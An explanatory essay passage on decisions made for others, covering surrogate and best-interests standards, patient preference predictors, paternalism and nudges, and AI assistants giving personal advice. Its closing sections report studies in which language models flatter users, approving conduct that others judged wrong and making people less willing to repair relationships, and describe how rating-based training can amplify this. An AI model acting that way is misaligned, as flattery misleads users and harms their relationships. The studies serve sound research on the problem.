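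Hawkins's conclusion seems right about Rupina, who wants to live and would lose months or years that she enjoys. It is harder to accept that past wishes never matter to a person's good. If a lifelong vegetarian with dementia asked for the sausages on another patient's plate and liked them, many families would feel that the staff had done something bad to her by serving them. Hawkins leaves open whether carers should follow a directive out of respect for the person who wrote it, so she could agree that the staff had failed to respect the woman while denying that the sausages were bad for her.

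## Deciding for another person

Rupina left instructions, but most people never write an advance directive, and those who do often fail to foresee the situation they end up in. Somebody else then has to decide, sometimes within minutes. Lawmakers and courts can't wait for an agreed theory of well-being, so they tell the decision-maker what to consider and whom to ask.

### Two standards

Suppose Mara's father has a severe stroke and can no longer follow a conversation. He then catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure, and his doctors ask Mara whether to treat him. She could try to work out what he would have chosen, which is called substituted judgement, or what would be better for him now, which is called the best-interests standard. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes both approaches as widely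 recognised.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into two parts. The first is a factual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if he could still decide. The second is a moral claim that people ought to do whatever he would have decided. Mara could be certain that her father would have refused the antibiotics and still doubt that she should let him die, especially if he seems to enjoy his days.

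The two standards can also give different answers because people don't always choose what is best for themselves. If Mara's father would have refused expensive care so that she could inherit more, Mara should refuse it under substituted judgement, although he gains nothing. Nobody can use substituted judgement to decide for a baby, who has never had views about medical treatment.

When a patient can't make decisions, most US states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, and tell the surrogate to choose as the patient would have chosen (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). But *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* mentions a study in which 78% of surrogates thought more about the patient's well-being than about the patient's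 preferences. Most of these surrogates were white, educated American women, so the figure may be different for other groups.

### Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act

England and Wales use the best-interests standard. It applies only when a person lacks the capacity to make the decision in question, and an unwise decision doesn't prove that someone lacks capacity. Nobody could use the law to keep Mara from moving just because the move looked foolish. Parliament did not define best interests. Under section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, Mara would have to take these steps for her father:

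1. Not decide merely on the basis of his age, his appearance, or assumptions that people might make because of his condition or behaviour.
2. Consider all the relevant circumstances she is aware of.
3. Consider whether he is likely to regain capacity, and when.
4. Involve him in the decision as far as is reasonably practicable.
5. If the treatment is necessary to keep him alive, not be motivated by a desire to bring about his death.
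6. Consider his past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced him, and anything else he would probably have considered.
7. Where it is practicable and appropriate, consult his carers, anyone he has named, and anyone with legal power to act for him.

The first step guards against a mistake that outsiders often make about disability. The explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* give the example of someone who assumes that a physically disabled person can't have a good quality of life and so shouldn't receive treatment. The third step matters because some decisions can wait until the person can make them.

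If Mara takes these steps and reasonably believes that her decision is in her father's best interests, she has complied with the law, even if she is wrong. The law doesn't require her to be certain, and Kant thought that nobody could be certain about such things.

It is less clear how much her father's own wishes should count. According to the explanatory notes, the test is objective, not substituted judgement, and none of the listed factors has priority. But the Law Commission, whose 1995 report was the basis for the Act, had wanted best interests to include a strong element of substituted judgement. In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James*, the first case under the Act to reach the UK Supreme Court, Hale (2013) held that the test is still one of best interests, but that a person's preferences are an important part of what those interests are. For example, she said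 it can't be in someone's best interests to give him food he dislikes when other, equally nutritious food is available.

That example is easy because the patient gives up nothing by getting what he likes. Section 4 is less helpful for someone like Rupina, whose past and present wishes conflict, because it lists both without ranking them. A separate legal rule covers some of these cases. If a patient has made a valid and applicable advance decision to refuse a treatment, doctors may not give that treatment, even if it would be best for the patient.

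### David James

In May 2012 David James, a musician of about 68, went into hospital with a minor problem and caught an infection there. He was soon on a ventilator in intensive care. Over the next few months he had a stroke and a cardiac arrest, and from July his doctors thought he could no longer make decisions about his treatment. But he recognised his wife and son and was pleased to see them. He kissed his wife when she leaned towards him, smiled as he turned the pages of a newspaper, and seemed to enjoy watching videos on his son's phone.

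A hospital asked the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who lack capacity, to declare that withholding three treatments would be in a patient's best interests if he got worse. The treatments were strong drugs to raise his blood pressure, a machine to do the work of his kidneys, and resuscitation if his heart stopped. All three are unpleasant or dangerous, and resuscitation can break ribs. His doctors all agreed that he should not have them. His family disagreed. They said he enjoyed their visits a lot, had recovered from every infection so far, and had been determined to beat cancer years before.

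An independent specialist sided with the doctors. In his first report he had gone further and advised against continuing even the existing treatment, because Mr James would never be able to work as a musician again. He later withdrew this, and the trial judge gave his opinion no extra weight. An adviser with a list of objective goods could easily make the same mistake, by focusing on the loss of the most impressive one, his work as a musician, and overlooking his family's visits.

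The trial judge, Peter Jackson, refused to make the declaration. Fifteen days later the Court of Appeal made it, after hearing that Mr James had become much worse. He died on 31 December. His widow appealed to the Supreme Court, which took the case because the two lower courts had reasoned so differently.

The courts disagreed about how to read a code of practice. Under the code, it may be best to withhold life-sustaining treatment when the treatment is futile or overly burdensome, or when the patient has no prospect of recovery. In the Court of Appeal, Sir Alan Ward thought that a treatment was futile unless it had a real prospect of curing or at least palliating the illness, and that recovery meant regaining enough health to avert death. The Supreme Court rejected both definitions. Lady Hale held that a treatment can benefit a patient without affecting the underlying disease, and that a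 patient recovers if he regains a quality of life that he himself would regard as worthwhile.

The appeal judges had also put other people's judgement in place of Mr James's. Ward said that Mr James, if fully informed, would have to recognise that treatment was futile. Arden, another judge, proposed that when in doubt the court should assume he would want what a reasonable person would want. Hale disagreed with both, because the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". She was right about Ward's argument in particular. He reasoned like an adviser who tells Mara that she wouldn't want the post if she really understood it. A man who wants a few more months of visits can accept everything his doctors tell him and still want the treatment.

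Hale's own test asks the decision-maker to do the following:

- look at the patient's welfare in the widest sense, including its social and psychological side
- consider what the treatment involves, how likely it is to work and what would follow for him
- try to take his place and ask what his attitude would be
- consult the people who look after him or care about his welfare, especially about that attitude

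She added that a patient's wishes need not prevail and that it may be impossible to find out what they are. In this case the lawyers agreed only that Mr James would probably want treatment until it became hopeless. That didn't help much, since the doctors and the family disagreed about whether treatment was already hopeless.

The Supreme Court decided that Jackson had reasoned correctly on the evidence he had, and that the Court of Appeal was right to make the declaration by the time it did. Hale said she would probably have ruled out resuscitation at the first hearing, but she did not think Jackson was wrong to leave it open. So two careful judges could apply the same test to the same facts and reach different conclusions. She thought an appeal court should be very slow to conclude that a trial judge got such a difficult case wrong.

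### A child's best interests

A court deciding where a child should live usually has much less evidence of the child's settled values than the judges had of Mr James's. In *Child-Custody Adjudication* (1975), the American legal scholar Robert Mnookin argued that the best-interests standard gives no definite answer in most custody disputes. He had made a similar complaint in *Foster Care in Whose Best Interest* (1973), arguing that judges who removed neglected children, mostly from poor families, had too much freedom to impose their own values.

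Mnookin (2014), in *Child Custody Revisited*, restates his argument. He treats the judge's decision as a problem of rational choice. The judge would have to list the possible outcomes of each arrangement, estimate how probable each one is, and give each a value that reflects how good it would be for the child. Mnookin argued that judges can't do this, for two reasons:

- In most cases, no psychological theory gives confident predictions of the long-term effects of living in one home rather than the other.
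- Even with accurate predictions, society has no clear consensus about the values that determine what is best for a child.

Suppose two loving parents each want custody of a seven-year-old boy. His mother would keep him at a demanding school, while his father would take him to live on a farm. Nobody knows how he would turn out in either home. But even a judge who knew that he would become an anxious surgeon with his mother and a contented gardener with his father would still have to decide which life was better.

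Kant described the same two difficulties. He thought that people can't foresee the results of their choices and have no definite idea of the happiness they want. But his second difficulty is one person's indecision, whereas Mnookin's is disagreement between people. A judge with firm views about the good life would not be undecided, but her certainty wouldn't help the boy much. Another judge might be just as certain that the other life was better, so the boy's home would depend on which of them heard the case.

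Mnookin makes an exception for easy cases, because people agree about what is very bad for children even when they disagree about what is best. If one home exposes a child to serious harm and the other is safe and familiar, the judge doesn't need a long-term forecast. But in many disputes, both parents are good enough.

Mnookin still stood by the argument in 2014. By then many American states had given judges a list of factors to consider, but he cites the legal scholar Katharine Bartlett's finding that the lists include everything that could be relevant. He thinks an indeterminate standard makes judges more likely to rely on intuition, and an Iowa appeal court admitted in 2010 that trial judges often have a gut feeling that one parent is a better fit.

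One remedy is to give judges less to decide. In 2002 the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed an "approximation rule", under which separated parents share the child's time in roughly the proportions in which they shared the care before. A judge can then look at what the parents have done instead of predicting what they will do. Bartlett also argues, in a paper summarised in Duke Law's *Abstracts and Papers*, that past caretaking should have explicit priority, since judges will otherwise go on reaching subjective and inconsistent decisions. Such a rule still depends on the value judgement that continuity is usually good for children, but the legislature makes that judgement once, in public, and parents can predict the result.

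### The UN Committee's answer

The United Nations has instead kept the individual assessment. Under the Convention on the Rights of the Child, a child's best interests must be a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child explains this requirement in *General comment No. 14* (2013), but says it is not trying to prescribe what is best for a child in any given situation. The Committee treats best interests as a right that children have, a principle for interpreting other laws, and a rule about how to make decisions.

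The Committee lists seven elements for the decision-maker to consider:

- the child's views
- the child's identity
- the family environment and the child's relationships
- care, protection and safety
- any situation of vulnerability, such as being a refugee
- health
- education

It doesn't rank them, and it says they can conflict. Keeping a family together, for example, may expose a child to violence. The decision-maker has to find out what each element means for this child and weigh it against the others, much as Mara's adviser did with her four goods.

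The procedure deals with Mnookin's first problem by making mistakes easier to correct. Because children change, the Committee prefers decisions that can be revised and wants regular reviews. Trained professionals should establish the facts, and the child should have a lawyer when a court formally determines what is best.

The Committee partly answers the problem of values by holding that nothing contrary to the rights in the Convention can be in a child's best interests. A judge may not, for instance, defer to a family tradition that violates those rights. But the Convention does not settle the choice between two decent homes, and here the Committee relies on written reasons. A judge must state which elements were relevant and how she weighed them, and must explain any decision that goes against the child's views. This requirement would expose some of the unstated predictions and preferences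 that worried Mnookin, though a judge who decides by intuition can often find respectable reasons afterwards.

The Committee also says that governments have used the idea of best interests to justify racist policies, and that parents have used it to defend their own interests in custody disputes. Mnookin would see this as a reason to prefer fixed rules. The Committee, by contrast, thinks the law goes against children's interests if it automatically gives parental responsibilities to either parent or to both. An individual assessment can suit an unusual child better than a rule can, provided the assessor judges well.

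### How well relatives predict

Substituted judgement can avoid the problem of values only if the surrogate knows the patient's values well enough to report them. In 2006, Shalowitz and his colleagues reviewed 16 studies that tested this with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described imaginary situations to the patients and asked which treatments they would want. In one, the patient has been in a coma for months and probably won't wake up, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stops. The surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers, and across 151 scenarios they were right about 68% of the time.

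Random guessing between yes and no would be right half the time, so 68% accuracy is not impressive. Even a higher percentage can be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

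Researchers use a statistic called kappa to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each group says yes:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the stroke drug, chance agreement is about 95.1%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

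The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict a patient's wishes better when families discuss them in advance. In the review by Shalowitz and colleagues, surrogates who had discussed the patient's treatment preferences were no more accurate than those who had not, and surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those who would be assigned by law. Some smaller studies listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* are more encouraging. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, prior discussion was associated with 29% higher accuracy, and in a 1997 study, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk to a researcher about his values. The benefit may depend on what families discuss, since a general remark like "I wouldn't want to be a burden" gives Mara very little help in deciding about antibiotics.

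Conversation may also make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate. In *I Wish I Knew*, the main difference among surrogates who had discussed end-of-life preferences with the patient was that they were less likely to say they didn't know. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people drew confidence from earlier conversations with their partners. They believed they should follow their partners' wishes but could not entirely put aside their own.

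These studies test whether a surrogate can predict a patient's answers about a hypothetical illness. The patient may be wrong about how he would feel once he was ill, as people often are about future events. Accuracy in predicting his answers therefore may not show whether the surrogate would choose what he would want when the time came.

### Statistical and personal predictors

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could do as well as a relative. Their rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if he has at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. Many of the scenarios gave no percentages, so the researchers had to interpret words like "unlikely". The rule takes no account of who the patient is, yet on the scenarios they could use it was right 78.5% of the time, about as often as surrogates who had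 known the patient for years (78.4%). These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why surrogates did better than 68%.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their attitudes and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then predict an incapacitated patient's preference from characteristics such as age, religion and education. If 90% of people like Mara's father would refuse antibiotics in his condition, the model would predict that he would too.

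Critics object that the model does not reflect the patient's own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a personalised predictor meant to answer this objection in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Developers would adjust a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, using the patient's writings and other records about him. Mara's father might have written letters about his own father's last months, and the system could use them even if he was nothing like the statistical average.

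Earp and colleagues have not finished testing their system. Two of the proposal's critics, Starke and Jox, have since helped to develop a similar prototype with somewhat different methods. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6%, which the developers said was as good as or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. But surrogates scored 68% on one set of scenarios and 78% on another, so comparing the prototype with earlier studies shows only that its accuracy is in the same range. In another study, a language model used interviews with people to predict a wide range of their attitudes and preferences, mostly not about medical decisions. It was about 85% accurate, which is close to how consistently people answer the same questions two weeks apart.

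Nobody can fully check such a prediction in a real case. The patient can't say whether it is right, and he may die because of it. If he recovers, his illness may have changed what he wants. Earp and colleagues reply that the same is true of relatives' predictions, so the best anyone can do is test both on people who can still answer.

### Why a correct prediction is not a decision

Even if a predictor were perfectly accurate, some people would still object to using it, because the patient would not have decided anything. If a friend of Mara's knew for certain that she would accept the management post, he would still have no right to sign the contract for her. Her signature commits her, and she might want to think for another week before giving it.

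The objection is correct, but it applies equally to relatives and machines. Mara's father can't decide about the antibiotics, so whoever answers for him must rely on a prediction or on a view of what is good for him. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes the narrower objection to statistical predictors that a decision should depend on the patient's own values, not on his age or race. This gives some reason to prefer letters to demographic data. But a relative who says "men of his generation never want a fuss" is also relying on demographic data, of rather poor quality.

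A patient can give someone authority in advance. If Mara's father had appointed her to decide for him, her decision would have an authority that no prediction has, even if she predicted his wishes badly. He could also have written that he wanted doctors to follow a predictor, as Shalowitz and colleagues suggest. Earp and colleagues mention another proposal, in which the system drafts an advance directive while the patient is still competent, and the patient corrects and approves it. The directive is then the patient's own decision, and he has had a chance to notice the system's mistakes about him.

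Surrogates seem willing to consult a predictor but not to obey it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, and 21 supported the idea. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to decide. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny people expensive care. In England, a prediction could at most be evidence of a patient's wishes, to consider along with everything else in section 4.

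### Mill's two arguments

Mara is a competent adult, so nobody needs to guess what she would decide. The question is whether anyone may interfere with her decision for her own good, which is called paternalism. In *On Liberty* (1859), the best-known attack on paternalism, John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force or social pressure against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. He had two quite different main reasons.

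Mill thought that even the most ordinary person knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else could, and cares more about how her life goes. Other people have to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit her case. He concluded that when society interferes with someone's private conduct, it will probably do so in the wrong way and in the wrong place.

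Mill's argument is plausible about Mara's present feelings but much less so about her future ones, since people often misjudge how long their feelings will last. An employer who had followed hundreds of new managers might predict Mara's mood next year better than she could. If this were his only argument, Mill would have to let the employer decide for her whenever the employer's records were good enough.

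Mill's other argument is about individuality. People develop their judgement and character by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them, and someone who lets others choose her plan of life doesn't get this exercise. Mill adds that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, her own way of living is best for her "because it is his own mode", not because it is the best in itself. This argument would hold even if an adviser could predict perfectly how each choice would turn out. If the employer chose the right post for Mara, she would still have missed the chance to work out what she cares about.

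The argument from individuality is strongest for choices like Mara's, which shape a whole life. It is weaker for seat belts, because few people express their character by not wearing one. On this argument, choosing is also only one good among others, so a large enough gain in health or safety might outweigh it. An absolute ban on paternalism needs a further argument, such as Kant's view that people are entitled to set their own ends.

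### Soft and hard paternalism

Mill thought an officer may pull a man back from a bridge that the officer knows to be unsafe if there is no time to warn him. The man wants to cross the river, not to fall into it, so stopping him does not go against his wishes. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the officer should warn the man and then let him choose.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). On his view, soft paternalism permits interfering with a dangerous choice only when the choice is not voluntary enough, or when someone needs time to find out whether it is. A choice may not be voluntary enough if the person is misinformed, drunk or confused. Hard paternalism permits interfering even with the informed and voluntary choices of a competent adult. A soft paternalist could delay Mara's letter of acceptance for a day if she had misread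 the rota and he could not reach her. Once she had read the rota properly, he would have to post the letter.

Few choices are fully informed or perfectly calm, so a soft paternalist who set a high standard for every choice would interfere nearly as often as a hard one. Feinberg's solution was to raise the standard with the stakes, so that a person needs to be clearer-headed and better informed to take a serious and irreversible risk than to order an unhealthy lunch. This is sensible, but an observer who thinks a choice is terrible can set the standard too high for the person to meet. The English rule that an unwise decision does not prove incapacity is a useful check against this.

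Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She thinks people are so prone to error that governments should sometimes forbid harmful choices, and she would ban cigarettes. She wants these laws to help people achieve their own goals, such as a long life, and to apply only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. For a smoker who has tried to stop for twenty years, her case is quite strong. But the ban would also apply to a smoker who knows the risks and thinks the pleasure is worth them, and a legislature can't tell the two apart.

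### Better off, as judged by themselves

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein try to help people without forbidding anything. They observe that a canteen manager has to put the food in some order and that people tend to take what they see first, so she might as well put the fruit in front of the cake. This is a nudge because it predictably changes what people do without removing any option or significantly changing what the options cost. An employer who automatically enrols staff in a pension scheme but lets them leave is also nudging them.

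Thaler and Sunstein want a cafeteria manager's nudges to make customers better off as judged by the customers themselves, not by her own idea of a good life. They don't treat whatever people choose as the measure of this, since people choose the cake when it comes first. They think people make choices that they would not make with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Their standard is therefore close to an informed-desire theory, and the manager has to work out what customers would want for lunch under those conditions.

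The economist Robert Sugden objects that there may be nothing for the manager to work out. "Preference purification and the inner rational agent" (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a customer called Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front. The paper compares him with an imaginary person called SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's feelings but never makes a mistake in reasoning. SuperReasoner may also feel more like cake when he sees the cake first. He knows that the order affects him, but this doesn't tell him whether he is right to want the cake or the fruit. If so, Joe has no hidden preference for the manager to discover, and she is following her own view of what is good for him when she puts the fruit first.

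In a 2018 reply, Sunstein distinguishes three kinds of case when testing whether a nudge makes people better off by their own judgment. In the first, people already have a clear aim and the nudge helps them achieve it, as a satnav helps a driver. In the second, they know they have a self-control problem, like a smoker who wishes he could stop. He thinks both kinds are common. In the third, people would be content with the result of either of two different nudges, or would come to prefer whatever the nudge led them to. Sunstein accepts that the test then gives no single answer, and suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people tend to pick when they have to make an active choice.

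The reply is convincing for satnavs but less so for self-control because, as Sugden argues, someone who says she ought to eat less cake may not want a canteen manager to do anything about it. The third kind of case is the most serious for Thaler and Sunstein, because a planner who looks directly at people's welfare needs a theory of what welfare is, and the phrase "as judged by themselves" was supposed to avoid the need for one.

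Mara's choice may well be of the third kind, since she might be happy with either life once she was living it. If an adviser steered her towards the post by describing it first and most warmly, the adviser could later say truthfully that Mara was happy with the result, but she could say the same if she had steered Mara towards staying. Unlike the canteen manager, the adviser is dealing with one person, so she can describe the options in one order and then the other, and ask Mara whether the order made a difference.

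## AI assistants as advisers

Mara could also put her question to an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT that a company builds on a large language model. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice. A company that trains its assistant to describe every option warmly misleads everyone who asks, many more people than a friend misleads by describing the management post too warmly.

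The company also has to decide what counts as a good answer without having met Mara. It can't observe her well-being directly, so it relies on what it can observe and hopes this reflects how well she is doing.

### What an assistant has to go on

The simplest signal of what is good for Mara is what she asks for. If she types "Help me write a letter accepting the post", the assistant can respect her right to decide by helping, but her request doesn't show whether she has decided well. She may be counting on visiting her father every other weekend, which the rota rules out, and the assistant could write a good letter without finding this out. Her instructions can also conflict. She might tell the assistant in the morning to be blunt with her, then ask it at midnight to say that she has made the right choice.

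Developers also learn from ratings. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains a second model to predict which they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly with the second model. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method is technically neutral between value systems, but that people's preferences don't necessarily match fuller ideas of a good life. One reason is that people rate advice when they read it, whereas Mara may need a year to find out whether she should have moved.

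Training can also magnify a small preference. Suppose two answers are equally useful but one is more flattering, and people choose the flattering one 55 times in 100. A system that always gives the answer with the higher predicted score will choose the flattering one every time. Developers usually limit how far training can change a model, so the real effect is weaker but in the same direction.

Having better judges assess advice only partly solves the problem of knowing what is good for someone. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to 50 requests for help with self-discipline from the forum site Reddit. Each request had two popular human replies and two generated with OpenAI's models GPT-4o and GPT-5. People used to giving advice, including teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, judged the replies without knowing where they came from. The judges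 ranked both models above the most popular human replies, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good.

This is decent evidence that the models' advice was clear and sensible. But the people who had asked for help never received the models' replies, so the judgements about long-term benefit are predictions about people the judges did not know.

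A company can also count how often people come back. Villiger (2026) notes in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that recommender systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix, typically assume that people most prefer whatever they are most likely to engage with. This assumption is especially doubtful for advice. If Mara gets a clear answer on Monday and accepts the post on Tuesday, she has no reason to ask again, but she may return every night for a month if the answers leave her worried.

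Another problem, which Villiger takes from the philosopher Sharadin, is that a system can make its predictions more accurate by changing what people like. If Netflix keeps suggesting a kind of film that a viewer only moderately enjoys, she may grow fond of it through repeated exposure, making the prediction that she would like it come true. Similarly, an assistant that kept describing management to Mara in glowing terms might produce the enthusiasm it had predicted.

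Personal details from a questionnaire or stored from earlier conversations can make an assistant's advice fit Mara better, but they can also mislead it. If she mostly opens the assistant after bad shifts, its stored summary will describe a nurse who hates her job. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, recommends combining what people say about themselves with records of what they do, because people can deceive or lack insight, and records are incomplete and need interpreting. Mara's searches for flats in the new city, for example, could reflect eagerness or dread. Even a perfect prediction of her choice would not show that the choice was good for her, as with the preference predictors for patients.

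### Written principles

Some developers publish documents on how their assistants should treat people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for them in January 2026. It tells Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, and not to encourage use or reliance that isn't in her genuine interest. It treats reliance as acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, has included a rule against sycophancy since 2025, and gives as the reason that an assistant exists to help users and not to flatter them.

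Developers can use such texts in training. In one method, constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers against a set of written principles, and the developer trains it on the results. Laukkonen and colleagues think methods like this could encourage virtues as well as forbid harms, though they say developers have so far used them mostly for safety. They also mention a risk that applies to training in general, which is that a model may learn a different aim that happened to coincide with the intended one during training.

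Even a model that followed its principles perfectly would have to apply them to a particular person. An informed-desire theorist would ask whether Mara would endorse something on reflection, and the constitution can't contain the answer. She might be glad to have talked over every difficult shift with a chatbot, or she might wish she had rung a friend.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models approve of what their users have done. Earlier research had mostly tested whether a model would agree with a stated claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Approval of a person's conduct is harder to check, because most personal questions have no agreed answer. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, a model can disagree with her and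 still please her by answering that she did what was right for her.

Researchers tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but on average the models responded that the writer was not at fault in 51% of them. Another test used statements describing deception, irresponsibility and other problematic actions. Of the answers that explicitly took a position, 47% approved of the action.

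The forum's voters are not authorities on how to behave, and Cheng and colleagues say the voters' views probably reflect American norms. Both the voters and the models had only one side of each quarrel, but the models' verdicts were more favourable than the voters' about half the time.

The researchers ran two experiments to find out how such answers affect people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which the forum had blamed them, then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people chatted for eight rounds about a real quarrel of their own with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the average answer after sycophantic advice differed from the average after non-sycophantic advice.

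| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In two experiments, sycophantic replies from an AI model made people less willing to repair a relationship by apologising, putting things right or changing their own behaviour. Yet participants rated these replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained an assistant on ratings or return visits would therefore push it towards giving such replies.

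The imagined quarrels compared people who were told they were right with people who were told they were wrong, so some of the gap may come from the effect of criticism and not only from flattery. The participants also reported their intentions straight after the conversation, and some may have cooled down and apologised anyway.

Cheng's results also don't show whether the flattered people were worse off, since apologising can be the decent thing to do and still be bad for the person who does it. A hedonist would have to compare an evening of feeling vindicated with the effects of a damaged friendship over several years. An objective list theorist can count the damaged friendship as a loss in itself. An informed-desire theorist can object to the advice whatever happens next. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the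 other person or consider their point of view. If Mara complained that her father was being selfish about the move, a sycophantic assistant might never lead her to ask what he was afraid of.

People may not see this as a fault in an adviser. Many of the 148 undergraduates surveyed by Kumar and colleagues said they would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like assistant or an ordinary chatbot than with one that acted like a coach. In a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people who received sycophantic advice over a longer period became less satisfied with their dealings with other people.

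### The AI Security Institute's trial

Whether people act on ordinary advice from an assistant and end up better off is a separate question from whether the advice is sycophantic. Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this in July 2025 with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population.

Most participants chose to discuss their health, career or relationships, and talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers varied three things about the model's instructions:

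- **Safety:** they either stressed safe practice or said little about it.
- **Actionability:** they asked for specific steps or for general advice.
- **Personal information:** they included the participant's background and questionnaire answers, or left them out.

Every combination of these gave eight conditions (2 × 2 × 2). In a ninth, the control, people talked to the model about a hobby or interest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the nine conditions. They measured well-being before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later, when about 95% of participants returned.

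At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, which had also received suggestions. Personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the safety and actionability instructions made no reliable difference.

People did not seem to be more careful when more was at stake. Another model rated how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People followed high-stakes advice in more than 60% of cases, with no clear difference from low-stakes advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues find this worrying. Following the advice might be reasonable if it was good, since a person with a serious problem has more to gain from acting on it, but the participants had little chance to check whether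 it was good.

The advice did not improve well-being more than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower on the researchers' combined measure than the hobby group. After two to three weeks the gap was 0.02, which can't be distinguished from zero. At the follow-up, participants whose model had personal information scored 0.05 points higher than those whose model had none, but no higher than the hobby group.

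People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, even in the hobby group, where the suggestions had nothing to do with anyone's problems. Perhaps people who are ready to make a change are more likely both to take advice and to feel better soon. Some may also have thought the researchers hoped they would follow the advice and feel better, and so reported that they did.

An average can hide serious harm to a few people, so the researchers also looked for individuals whose depression or anxiety had become noticeably worse. This was true of about 6–8% of people in each condition, including the hobby group. The similar rates are reassuring about a single conversation, but not about someone in crisis who talks to an assistant for hours every night.

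### What the trial could not measure

Participants reported whether they had followed the advice, and nobody checked. Someone told to exercise more might count one walk as following the advice. The trial used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and companies have released several generations of models since. Newer models might give better advice, although the experts in Kumar's study preferred GPT-4o to its successor.

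A separate model checked each of GPT-4o's answers before participants saw it and replaced any that it flagged as harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged answers and estimated that 22 of the 2,302 participants would otherwise have seen at least one potentially harmful answer.

To build this filter, the researchers asked clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors to grade examples of advice from safe to severely harmful. The graders often disagreed. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 across subject areas. The researchers left out the least consistent graders and the most disputed examples before training the filter. That made sense for catching clearly dangerous advice, but the disagreement means a developer can't reliably learn what is good for users simply by asking professionals.

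Everyone in the trial, including the control group, talked to a chatbot, so the results also can't show whether Mara would be better off discussing her job with an assistant, discussing it with a friend, or going for a walk.

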